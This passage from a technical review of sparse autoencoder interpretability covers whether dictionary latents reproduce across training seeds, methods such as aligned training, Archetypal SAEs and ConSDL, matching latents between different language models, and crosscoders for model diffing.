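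For someone who wants to use one particular latent, whether that latent returns matters more than the average over the dictionary. Retraining a few SAEs gives a rough answer, because a latent with only a 50% chance of returning in each new run would appear in all of four runs about 6% of the time. If retraining takes too much compute, statistics from a single run can help. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six such statistics predicted which latents were stable with an AUC of 0.87. That is accurate enough for choosing which latents to check first, but a latent that someone plans to edit should also pass the ablation test with its match from another seed.

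## Why retrained dictionaries differ and how to make them agree

When two runs disagree, either the layer has no definite list of features or training failed to find it. One argument that a definite list should exist combines two theorems, one about how networks represent the causes of their inputs and one about when sparse coding has only one solution.

### The argument for a unique answer

Klindt and colleagues start from a result by Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. It concerns networks trained to classify their inputs, such as pictures of objects. Behind every picture is a list of variables z, such as position and colour, and an unknown function g turns z into the picture. Four assumptions matter most:

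- Each class c has a central point v_c on a sphere, and there are enough of these points, sufficiently spread out.
- The variables of a picture from class c lie on the same sphere, clustered around v_c. Their probability density is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is.
- Different values of z never produce the same picture.
- Training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

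Under these assumptions, the network's activation vector f(g(z)) is a linear function of z. A short calculation shows why. At the lowest possible loss, the network's predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For two equally common classes a and b with classifier weights w_a and w_b, equating the predicted and true log odds gives

(w_a − w_b) · f(g(z)) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z

Each pair of classes adds one linear equation, and with enough of them the activation vector can only be a linear function of z.

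A linear map can still mix the variables, so that each neuron responds to several. Sparse coding is supposed to undo the mixing. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions, including bounds on the number of samples, under which the dictionary and codes are unique except for changes such as reordering and rescaling. Under these conditions, any sparsity-constrained algorithm that reconstructs the data finds the original dictionary, so training runs with different seeds would return the same latents, apart from those changes.

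### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem about classifiers requires as many neurons as variables, so it does not cover superposition, the case for which researchers need large dictionaries. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also point out that the two theorems describe different kinds of variables. Points spread over a sphere almost always have non-zero values in every coordinate, while sparse coding needs most values to be zero.

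Hillar and Sommer's result also applies only to an algorithm that reconstructs the data, and real training stops short of the lowest possible loss. The TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left 11% of the variance unexplained. Klindt and colleagues suggest that weak encoders and poor optimisation may explain why SAE features are not unique in practice. That is plausible, but the theorems do not establish that a language model's layer has a unique set of features.

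### Four sources of disagreement

**Local minima.** Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse how SAE training can get stuck in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an approximate loss that treats features one at a time. As long as each latent keeps firing for the same features, this loss is convex in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed. They call this piecewise biconvexity. The loss need not be convex when both sets of weights change together, so it can have many points where changing either set alone does not lower it.

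Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. One latent fires on both with strength 1 and has the decoder column (1/2, 1/2), while a second latent is dead. The SAE reconstructs both features as (1/2, 1/2), for a total squared error of 1. A small change to only the live latent's encoder or only its decoder column doesn't reduce the error, and the dead latent receives no gradient, so training stops, although two working latents could bring the error to zero.

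The live latent could just as well point along (0.96, 0.28) or (0.28, 0.96), with matching encoder weights. The total error is 1 in both cases, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.54. Two training runs with different seeds could therefore fail in the same way but learn different directions.

Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima exist for every achievable division of features among latents that gives at least one latent several features. They do not show how often training ends in one, and training may be able to leave one by changing the encoder and decoder together. The analysis also requires features to be very rare. With 1,000 features, each may be active on at most 0.1% of inputs, but the rate in their own benchmark is about 1%. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, resampling dead latents after 5,000 steps lowered the final loss, which gives their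 account some indirect support.

They also show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any feature. For example, four ReLU latents in the plane, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, reconstruct every point exactly if each has the same encoder and decoder direction. Rotating all four by any angle gives another exact solution. A sparsity penalty discourages this particular solution because it represents a feature along (1, 0) with a total activation of 1.41, while a correct latent needs only 1. But sparsity penalties can also favour incorrect latents, as absorption showed.

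**Separate encoder and decoder weights.** The usual loss does not directly tie a latent's encoder row to its decoder column. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) define a latent's alignment score as the dot product of the two. In SAEs for Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. In one SAE for Pythia, latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in a larger dictionary (correlation 0.65) and had somewhat better automatic descriptions (correlation 0.32).

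**Rare features.** A latent learns only from inputs on which it fires, so the direction of a rare feature is harder to learn. *Beyond SAEs* tests this with 3,072 artificial features in 768 dimensions, about 60 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between the true directions and the learned directions matched to them one-to-one was 0.98 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. In the most uneven setting, where the rarest feature appeared on about 0.2% of inputs instead of 2%, the average cosine fell to 0.33 for ReLU and 0.76 for TopK. With 12,288 features, both SAEs did badly even when all features were equally common, so rarity is only part of the difficulty.

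Some features have no single correct split into latents. Suppose a network represents the time of day on a circle, and all times are equally common. Twelve evenly spaced latents reconstruct the circle equally well wherever the first one sits, so the random seed can determine their positions.

Dictionaries can also describe a broad concept in several reasonable ways, and a matching score would count many of them as disagreements. In *Beyond SAEs*, a small dictionary for the image model CLIP had one latent for golden retrievers. A larger dictionary from the same method had six related latents for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept an almost identical retriever latent at both sizes.

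### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung's remedy in *Aligned Training* fixes every alignment score at 1. They motivate this value with the case of one latent and one activation vector x. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (w · x)d, so x must be a multiple of d, and substituting this gives w · d = 1. Training adjusts a free vector a for each latent and computes the encoder row from it:

w = a + d(1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²

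For d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), the correction adds 0.8 along d and gives w = (1, 0.5), whose dot product with d is 1. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in all other directions, which is necessary for separating the features of latents whose directions overlap. Making the two weight matrices identical, a stricter constraint, also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

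Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. Aligned training improved reconstruction at equal sparsity and, in the smallest dictionaries, reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero. The reconstruction advantage remained after 500 million tokens. The method adds no settings to tune, and one run took about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

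For TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries from different seeds were also more similar to each other throughout training. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better agreement among working latents, because having fewer dead latents raises the average similarity by itself. The constraint removes only one of the 2,304 degrees of freedom in each encoder row of these SAEs. It may guide training towards better solutions, but it leaves too much freedom to guarantee a unique one.

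### Archetypal SAEs

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make dictionaries more reproducible by tying them to the data. The method first groups the activation vectors with k-means clustering and collects the cluster centres in a matrix C. Each dictionary direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version adds a correction of limited length:

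direction i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + rᵢ, where ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ δ

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the reported stability comes from the starting point. In the public implementation, W starts as the identity matrix and every run uses the same centres, so the two dictionaries are identical before training. High similarity after training shows that they stayed close, whereas dictionaries with different starting points would have to converge to become similar.

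To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting dictionary. Distance here is 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower means more similar:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
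| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more reproducible than the Archetypal SAE and reconstructed better. In a further test on Pythia-160M, the Archetypal SAEs had independent random starts. Their nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

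A large mean activation can also inflate the similarity. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the mean activation reduced both to about zero. The figures in the table include this correction.

Brzozowski and Chung, who also developed a competing method, tested only one layer of a small language model and pictures of rabbits from one image model, and they did not search for better settings. Still, the comparison with a shared starting point directly tests the explanation, and it leaves little reason to think the constraint causes the agreement. Archetypal SAEs may have other uses, since each direction stays close to a blend of representative data points.

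### Sparse coding during training

*Beyond SAEs* introduces Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which removes the encoder altogether. Better codes during training should help different runs find the same directions. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run 30 rounds of FISTA to find a sparse code for every activation vector.
2. Keep the chosen latents and refit their strengths for five rounds without the sparsity penalty, which corrects shrinkage.
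3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

If s is the cosine between an active latent and its most similar active neighbour, the penalty is essentially (s − μ)² when s exceeds a margin μ. This discourages duplicate directions in the dictionary.

On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and feature frequency. In tests on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with three seeds per setting, its average matched cosine was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 across six SAE designs. The strengths of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the SAEs. ConSDL's gain over the best SAE design on each measure was 2% for the cosine and 13% for the correlation.

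ConSDL's advantage was larger in wide dictionaries on image models. With 12,288 latents on CLIP, the matched cosine was 0.78 for ConSDL, 0.56 for TopK and 0.53 for ReLU. About 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches, compared with 4,000 for ReLU.

One choice in the experiment favours ConSDL over the TopK designs. For ConSDL and ReLU, the experimenters tried several penalties and, among those that gave roughly the target sparsity, picked the one with the best product of cross-seed similarity and usable latents, so they selected partly on the score they report. They also left out Archetypal SAEs and DL-FISTA because they could not get either to train stably in their settings.

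ConSDL's gains require more computation. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token as TopK to train and 22 times as long to compute codes afterwards, not counting the time to run the language model. The largest model tested had 162 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the gains hold for models with billions.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

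Dictionaries can easily be made to agree without containing any information about the network. For example, freezing the decoder at the same random directions in every run gives a shared fraction of 100%. Similar but less obvious cases occur with methods that learn from the data.

For example, different seeds can still all learn the absorbed dictionary from the earlier example under aligned training. The columns of that dictionary are p and (p + c)/√2, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". Encoder rows p − c and √2c give exactly the right codes for this dictionary, and both latents have an alignment score of 1.

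Choosing a dictionary by agreement alone can favor one with many redundant latents, as tests of ConSDL's separate parts show. On CLIP, a version without the similarity penalty scored 0.85 for agreement, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Adding the penalty left one duplicate and lowered agreement to 0.78.

Making dictionaries more consistent can also make their latents match human concepts less well. *Beyond SAEs* tested iSAE, which penalises dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction. On CLIP with 12,288 latents, iSAE was more consistent than TopK, with a matched cosine of 0.68, but its best single latents scored only 0.24 at recognising image classes, compared with 0.46 for TopK. The difference nearly disappeared with five latents per class, so the information was present but spread over several latents. ConSDL scored close to the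 best SAEs on such tests but was not consistently better.

On artificial data, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, across methods and settings. Much of this correlation may arise because both tend to be higher on easier datasets. It is therefore weaker evidence that the method with the most agreement on a given network is also the most accurate.

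Agreement between dictionaries is therefore informative only when the runs start from independent random weights and when it is considered alongside reconstruction at equal L0, the number of live and distinct latents, and a test of concept match. If a new constraint raises agreement and leaves these other measures unchanged, there is evidence that the dictionary is more reproducible but not that it is more correct.

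Outside information can help choose between dictionaries that fit equally well. Tang and colleagues add a penalty that pulls a few latents towards known directions, or anchors, such as the average activation vectors of labelled classes. On artificial data, this raised the share of unanchored features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. On CLIP, 30 anchors raised the average best match with class averages from 0.52 to 0.85, but the class averages were not centred, so a shared mean may account for part of the gain. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the penalty made dictionaries trained from different seeds agree more.

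### Whether consistency should be a requirement

Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers should treat consistency as a primary goal when they design SAEs. As Brzozowski and Chung describe the argument, inconsistent features undermine claims about circuits, the groups of features through which a network carries out a computation. If retraining the SAE replaces the features, it is unclear whether the circuit belonged to the network or to one training run of the SAE. Consistency is also a practical goal because researchers can measure it on real activations, where the true features are unknown.

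Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as one useful decomposition among several. The interpretable orphans on Pythia support this view, since discarding every latent that failed to return would have removed the one for Supreme Court citations. The golden retriever example also supports it, because a dictionary with one latent for the breed and another with six latents for its parts can both be accurate. Requiring every latent to return would favor whichever level of detail the training method happens to produce.

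A consistency requirement would also need a precise test, and the existing tests conflict. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Song and colleagues found them more consistent in their selected settings. Different rates of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. The teams also meant different things by "independent runs". Fel and colleagues varied the order of the training data but started from the same dictionary, whereas the other two teams kept the order fixed and varied the starting dictionary.

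The two sides disagree most deeply about whether a layer has one correct list of features. ConSDL's results fit either view. Its agreement on real networks is well below its near-perfect scores on artificial data, which could mean the method still misses real features or some parts of the activations have no single best way to be split into features.

How much consistency is needed depends on the claim. A claim that a network represents deception with a particular feature needs evidence that the feature, or at least its effect on the output, reappears in independent runs. Finding errors in a dataset requires less consistency. The latent that exposed wrong labels in CoLA would have been just as useful if no other run had found it, because people could check the labels directly.

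## Matching features between different models

Two separately trained networks, unlike two dictionaries for the same network, have no common activation space. Suppose we rotate all the activation vectors of a two-neuron layer by 90 degrees and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network's outputs stay the same. A feature that pointed along (1, 0) now points along (0, 1), so the cosine between its old and new directions is 0, although it is active on the same inputs with the same strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that nothing forces two models to have the same rotation. If the two models' layers differ in width, the cosine is undefined.

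The cosine between decoder directions from two models can be calculated if the models have equal width, but equal width alone does not make it meaningful. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares decoder directions from two models directly because both have the GPT-2 architecture, which is not a sufficient reason unless one model started from the other's weights. For models of different widths, it compares directions through the vocabulary, using the approximately 42,000 tokens that both tokenisers contain. This gives the directions a common set of axes, but it captures only how a direction relates to individual tokens.

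Another option is to estimate the rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs failed badly on the same kind of model trained from another seed. The paper then uses one batch of paired activation vectors x and y to find the rotation Q that minimises the sum of ‖Qx − y‖². With this correction, the SAEs again explained 85–99% of the variance at the internal layers of Pythia-70M. The method needs layers of equal width, and good reconstruction does not show which individual latents correspond.

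### Correlating activity

To match individual latents, researchers run both models on the same text and correlate the latents' strengths. Suppose latent a belongs to the first model and latents b and c to the second, with these strengths over eight tokens:

- a = (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 1)
- b = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0)
- c = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0)

The means of a and b are 0.75 and 0.375. Subtracting them and taking the cosine gives a correlation of 5.75 / √(9.5 × 3.875) = 0.95. Correlation does not depend on scale, so b being weaker than a does not lower the result.

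Latent c fires on only one of the three tokens that activate a, but its correlation with a is 0.78. If a stands for French words and c only for "merci", they would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. It therefore helps to also report the overlap in firing, which is two of three tokens for b and one of three for c.

The correlation has to include the zeros. Without them, only the third and sixth tokens would remain for a and b, and the correlation would rise to 1 even though a fires on the eighth token and b does not. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps the zeros because two latents differ when one fires and the other does not.

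Rare latents can also match by chance. Suppose 10,000 latents in the second SAE each fire on one random token in a 30,000-token sample. A latent in the first SAE that also fires on one random token then has about a 28% chance of correlating perfectly with at least one of them. Using longer samples reduces this risk, and so does requiring a minimum number of activations, which *SharedSAE* sets at 10 for separately trained SAEs.

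### Lining up tokens and layers

Correlating two models' features requires a common list of positions, but one tokeniser may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adds tokens on the shorter side until the two pieces match. It then takes the activation vector at the last token of each piece, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole piece. The algorithm aligned more than 99% of the text in tests with two pairs of models. Embedding models avoid the problem because they produce one vector for a whole text, so each text counts as one position.

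Researchers also have to decide which layers to compare. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) pooled the latents from all layers of Pythia-160M, a small transformer language model with 12 layers, and did the same for a small 24-layer language model with a different architecture, Mamba. The best match for a latent in layer l of Pythia was usually near layer 2l of Mamba, at the same relative depth. Comparing layers at the same relative depth is therefore a sensible starting point, but searching neighbouring layers as well is safer.

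Matching each latent with its most correlated partner can pair several latents with the same one. In the eight-token example, if a is the only latent in the first model that fires on these tokens, it is the most correlated partner of both b and c, while its own is b. Requiring matches to be mutual keeps the pair a and b and leaves c unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm also gives one-to-one pairs, but any one-to-one rule can miss a real relationship if the second model has split one broad feature into several narrower ones.

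### Single neurons

Researchers matched neurons between models long before they had SAEs for language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, matched neurons and groups of neurons in separately trained image networks. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which reused their method, simple edge detectors reappeared reliably, while features with more semantic content sometimes differed. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to different kinds of image models and kept neurons that were among each other's nearest neighbours. The matched neurons helped an image generator reproduce sketches and cartoons.

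*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across models. These "universal" neurons usually had clear meanings.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted mutual nearest neighbours in language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.5–0.7, so ten times as many neurons gave about three to five times as many matches, a smaller share of the total. Their explanation is that larger models give more features a neuron of their own, but the number of features in superposition grows faster, and each model mixes those differently. If this is right, SAEs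 should find matches that comparing single neurons misses. Wang and colleagues' results fit this, since the neurons of Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity but many of the two models' latents matched.

### Comparing the geometry of matched latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched latents are also arranged alike. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, are their counterparts close together in the other? They worked mostly with published SAEs, for models that share a tokeniser, and proceeded in four steps:

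1. They ran both models on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text, depending on the models, and paired each latent with the most correlated latent in the other SAE.
2. They removed unsuitable pairs, as described below.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs.
4. They repeated the comparison with the pairs shuffled at random.

The filter removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that shared no word among their five strongest tokens, and many-to-one matches. It also removed "non-concept" latents, which fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or end-of-text markers. Otherwise, a latent that fires on "!" after a name might match one that fires on "!" after a word about food. Typically, about 20% of pairs remained.

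Their main measure of geometry was SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). Row i of matrix X and row i of matrix Y hold the decoder directions of the two features in pair i. A singular value decomposition reduces each matrix to its main directions. The method then finds the weights u and v that maximize the correlation between the columns Xu and Yv across the pairs. It then finds further pairs of columns that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations. Rotating either activation space does not change the score, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

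SVCCA can be high by chance when there are few pairs. With three pairs in two dimensions, it is normally 1 whatever the pairing, because two columns are enough to fit any three centred values. The score for shuffled pairs shows how large this effect is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that greater model width or depth alone can also inflate similarity scores.

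For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for matched pairs and 0.009 for shuffled ones. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and similarity for the first layer was never significantly above chance. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, SVCCA was 0.3, and only 7% of pairs were left after filtering.

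Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents that fire on words from one category, using middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B:

| Category | Pythia, matched | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, matched | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
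| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every difference was significant except the one for countries in Gemma. The highest score, for emotions in Pythia, comes from just 24 pairs, several of which fire on the same few words, such as "free" and "pain".

Removing many-to-one matches raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, but changed it little for most other layer pairs. Lan and colleagues tested the punctuation filter on two SAEs trained with different seeds for a one-layer model. Removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

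Lan and colleagues introduced this filter after noticing that such pairs lowered the scores. The results therefore show a similar arrangement in both models only for a selected minority of latents, and the researchers do not claim that the dictionaries as a whole are similar.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the SAE

Wang and colleagues' study helps to separate differences between models from differences between SAEs. Over one million tokens, the average correlation of a Pythia latent with its best match was:

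- 0.81 in a retrained SAE on the same Pythia model
- 0.76 in an SAE on a Pythia model trained from another seed
- 0.74 in the SAEs on Mamba

For Mamba, the average best correlation is 0.26 below a perfect match, and retraining the SAE alone accounts for 0.19 of that gap. The change of architecture seems to add only 0.02, though its true effect may be somewhat larger. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia latent had about twice as many candidate matches there as in the other Pythia model, and a larger pool tends to raise the best correlation.

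More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple latents that fire on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 were not interpretable.

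Peng and colleagues found similar cases in October 2026, when they compared SAEs for two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron, on 89 million texts. In one pair, both latents fire on texts that clarify what a term means, but their correlation is only 0.35. A sentence about what "Stansted" usually refers to activates the Gemini latent but not the Nemotron one. Peng and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common such pairs are. Together with the eight-token example, they suggest that no threshold is right for every latent, since a threshold of 0.7 would reject the pair for clarifying terms but accept the narrower latent c.

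They also matched the SAEs one-to-one at nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the number of matched pairs rose, but the share of latents that matched generally fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that both models might represent the same features along different directions. The falling share could mean that this does not hold for rarer features, or that SAEs recover them less reliably.

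### Common text or common computation

The main objection to these results is that latents may match only because both models receive the same text. Any network that passes the current word on to its next layer can have a latent for "the", and two such latents will correlate almost perfectly. The matches above 0.95 are therefore the least informative about what the models compute. Lan and colleagues require matched latents to share a word among the tokens that activate them most strongly, which also favours latents of this kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that similarity between representations depends on the inputs as well as on the models.

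**Untrained models.** Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers, since retitled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), also describes a control that replaces a trained model's word embeddings with random noise. Interpretability scores then fell almost to chance, so they depend on the SAE receiving information about the words.

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs on a version with random weights. SVCCA scores were very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filter. This counts against the objection that features could match without learned computation, but the SAEs were poor. They were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published SAEs, and even between trained models only 2–4% of pairs from such SAEs passed the filter. A more direct control would match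 SAEs from two different untrained models. If these matched as well as SAEs from trained models, learned computation would not be needed to explain the matches.

Dravid and colleagues compared untrained models with each other and found very few matching neurons, with no consistent increase with size. This is good evidence for neurons, but it does not carry over to SAE latents. Random weights mix the words differently in each network, so single neurons would rarely match, but an SAE might undo the mixing. In a second control, they misaligned the inputs of trained models, and the increase with size disappeared. This rules out chance matches among many candidates as the explanation for the increase, but latents that merely detect the same word would also stop matching when the inputs are misaligned.

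Features that match on one dataset may not match on text from other domains. If the French passages in a sample are all recipes, and the sample has no other recipes, a latent for French in one model will match a latent for cooking in another. Adding French legal texts would separate them, because only the latent for French would activate on those texts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation alone cannot determine what a representation stands for in such cases. Lan and colleagues obtained similar results with a second dataset, but both datasets were mostly general web text, so this was a weak test of whether the matches hold in other domains.

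Dravid and colleagues used the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, to find a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and has a match in another model, OPT. They then used the neuron to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a JavaScript neuron without a match. The neuron clearly still identifies JavaScript in the new data, but it is only one selected neuron, and they did not test whether its match in OPT identifies the same code.

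The features an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for a single model on different kinds of text, the SAEs shared only 26–59% of their features. Comparisons between models should therefore use SAEs trained on the same text. Otherwise, a difference in data may look like a difference between models.

Ablation can show whether a model uses the features it shares with another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off universal neurons clearly changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the others had little effect. The second result needs replication, because it is surprising if the other neurons are the large majority, as they were in Gurnee and colleagues' study. Either way, the ablations show that the shared neurons matter in each model, but not that they do the same job in different models.

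Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by examining how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", a language model tends to predict "B", and transformers do this using two kinds of attention head together. Wang and colleagues replaced activations along chosen paths through Mamba and found a similar procedure. One part of the model combines information about A and B, and the model retrieves it when A appears again. The main difference is that Mamba stores the information one token later. This is evidence that the two architectures share some computation, but it covers only one simple behaviour, and the study did not measure the similarity quantitatively.

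The most direct test of matched latents would adapt Li's ablation experiment from retrained SAEs to different models. Researchers would remove a latent from one model and its match from the other, then compare how next-token probabilities change on new text. Two latents that only reflect the same words could have correlated activations but affect these probabilities differently when removed.

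## Training one dictionary for several models

Matching separately trained SAEs can understate what two models have in common, because the SAEs differ at random. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that a single sparse code must reconstruct the activations of all of them. Each latent then has a direction in every model, so no matching is needed.

### The crosscoder

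Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can compare layers of one model or different models. For two models A and B, it takes the activation vectors x_A and x_B that the models compute for the same token and produces one code:

z = ReLU(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + c)

Each model has its own decoder:

x̂_A = D_A z + b_A

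x̂_B = D_B z + b_B

Training minimises the average of

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the columns for latent i in D_A and D_B. The models can differ in width because each has its own matrices. A crosscoder treats two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point in different directions.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two columns, one for each model, rather than using the length of the two columns joined together. If the columns have lengths 0.9 and 0.1, setting the shorter one to zero lowers the sum by 0.1, but lowers the joint length, √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.906, by only 0.006. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes much harder toward removing a latent from a model where its column is short. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that model-exclusive latents do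 not appear when the penalty uses the joint length.

Researchers mostly use crosscoders for model diffing, which means finding how two related models differ, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots of one model taken during training to follow how its features emerge.

### Shared and model-specific latents

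Both models use the same strength zᵢ, so the column lengths show how much latent i contributes to each model's reconstruction. The relative decoder norm is the second model's share of the total:

rᵢ = ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A latent with a norm of 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second has a relative norm of 0.1 and counts as specific to the first model. Equal norms give 0.5, so the latent counts as shared. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version, the relative norms clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1.

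The cut-offs are a convention, and so is the formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm:

½ (1 + (‖bᵢ‖ − ‖aᵢ‖) / max(‖aᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖))

For norms of 0.9 and 0.1, this formula gives 0.056 and the other gives 0.1. For norms of 0.85 and 0.15, they give 0.088 and 0.15, so a cut-off of 0.1 would class the same latent differently depending on the formula.

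If one model started from the other's weights, the angle between the two columns is also informative. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare three language models before and after six kinds of preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. They sorted the shared latents into those that tuning preserved, strengthened, weakened or rotated. Direct preference optimization was associated with rotation, though the effects of each method varied between model families.

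A latent's decoder norms measure how much it adds to each model's reconstruction, but not which model activates it. *fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders spanning several layers, the decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers drove each latent's activation. Similarly, in a crosscoder for two models, a latent with a relative norm of 0.5 could be activated by only one of them. Comparing the latent's entries in W_A x_A and W_B x_B would show whether this is the case.

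### How the L1 penalty creates false exclusivity

A relative norm near 0 or 1 can be misleading even when the groups look clearly separated. Minder and colleagues identified two causes, both due to the L1 penalty.

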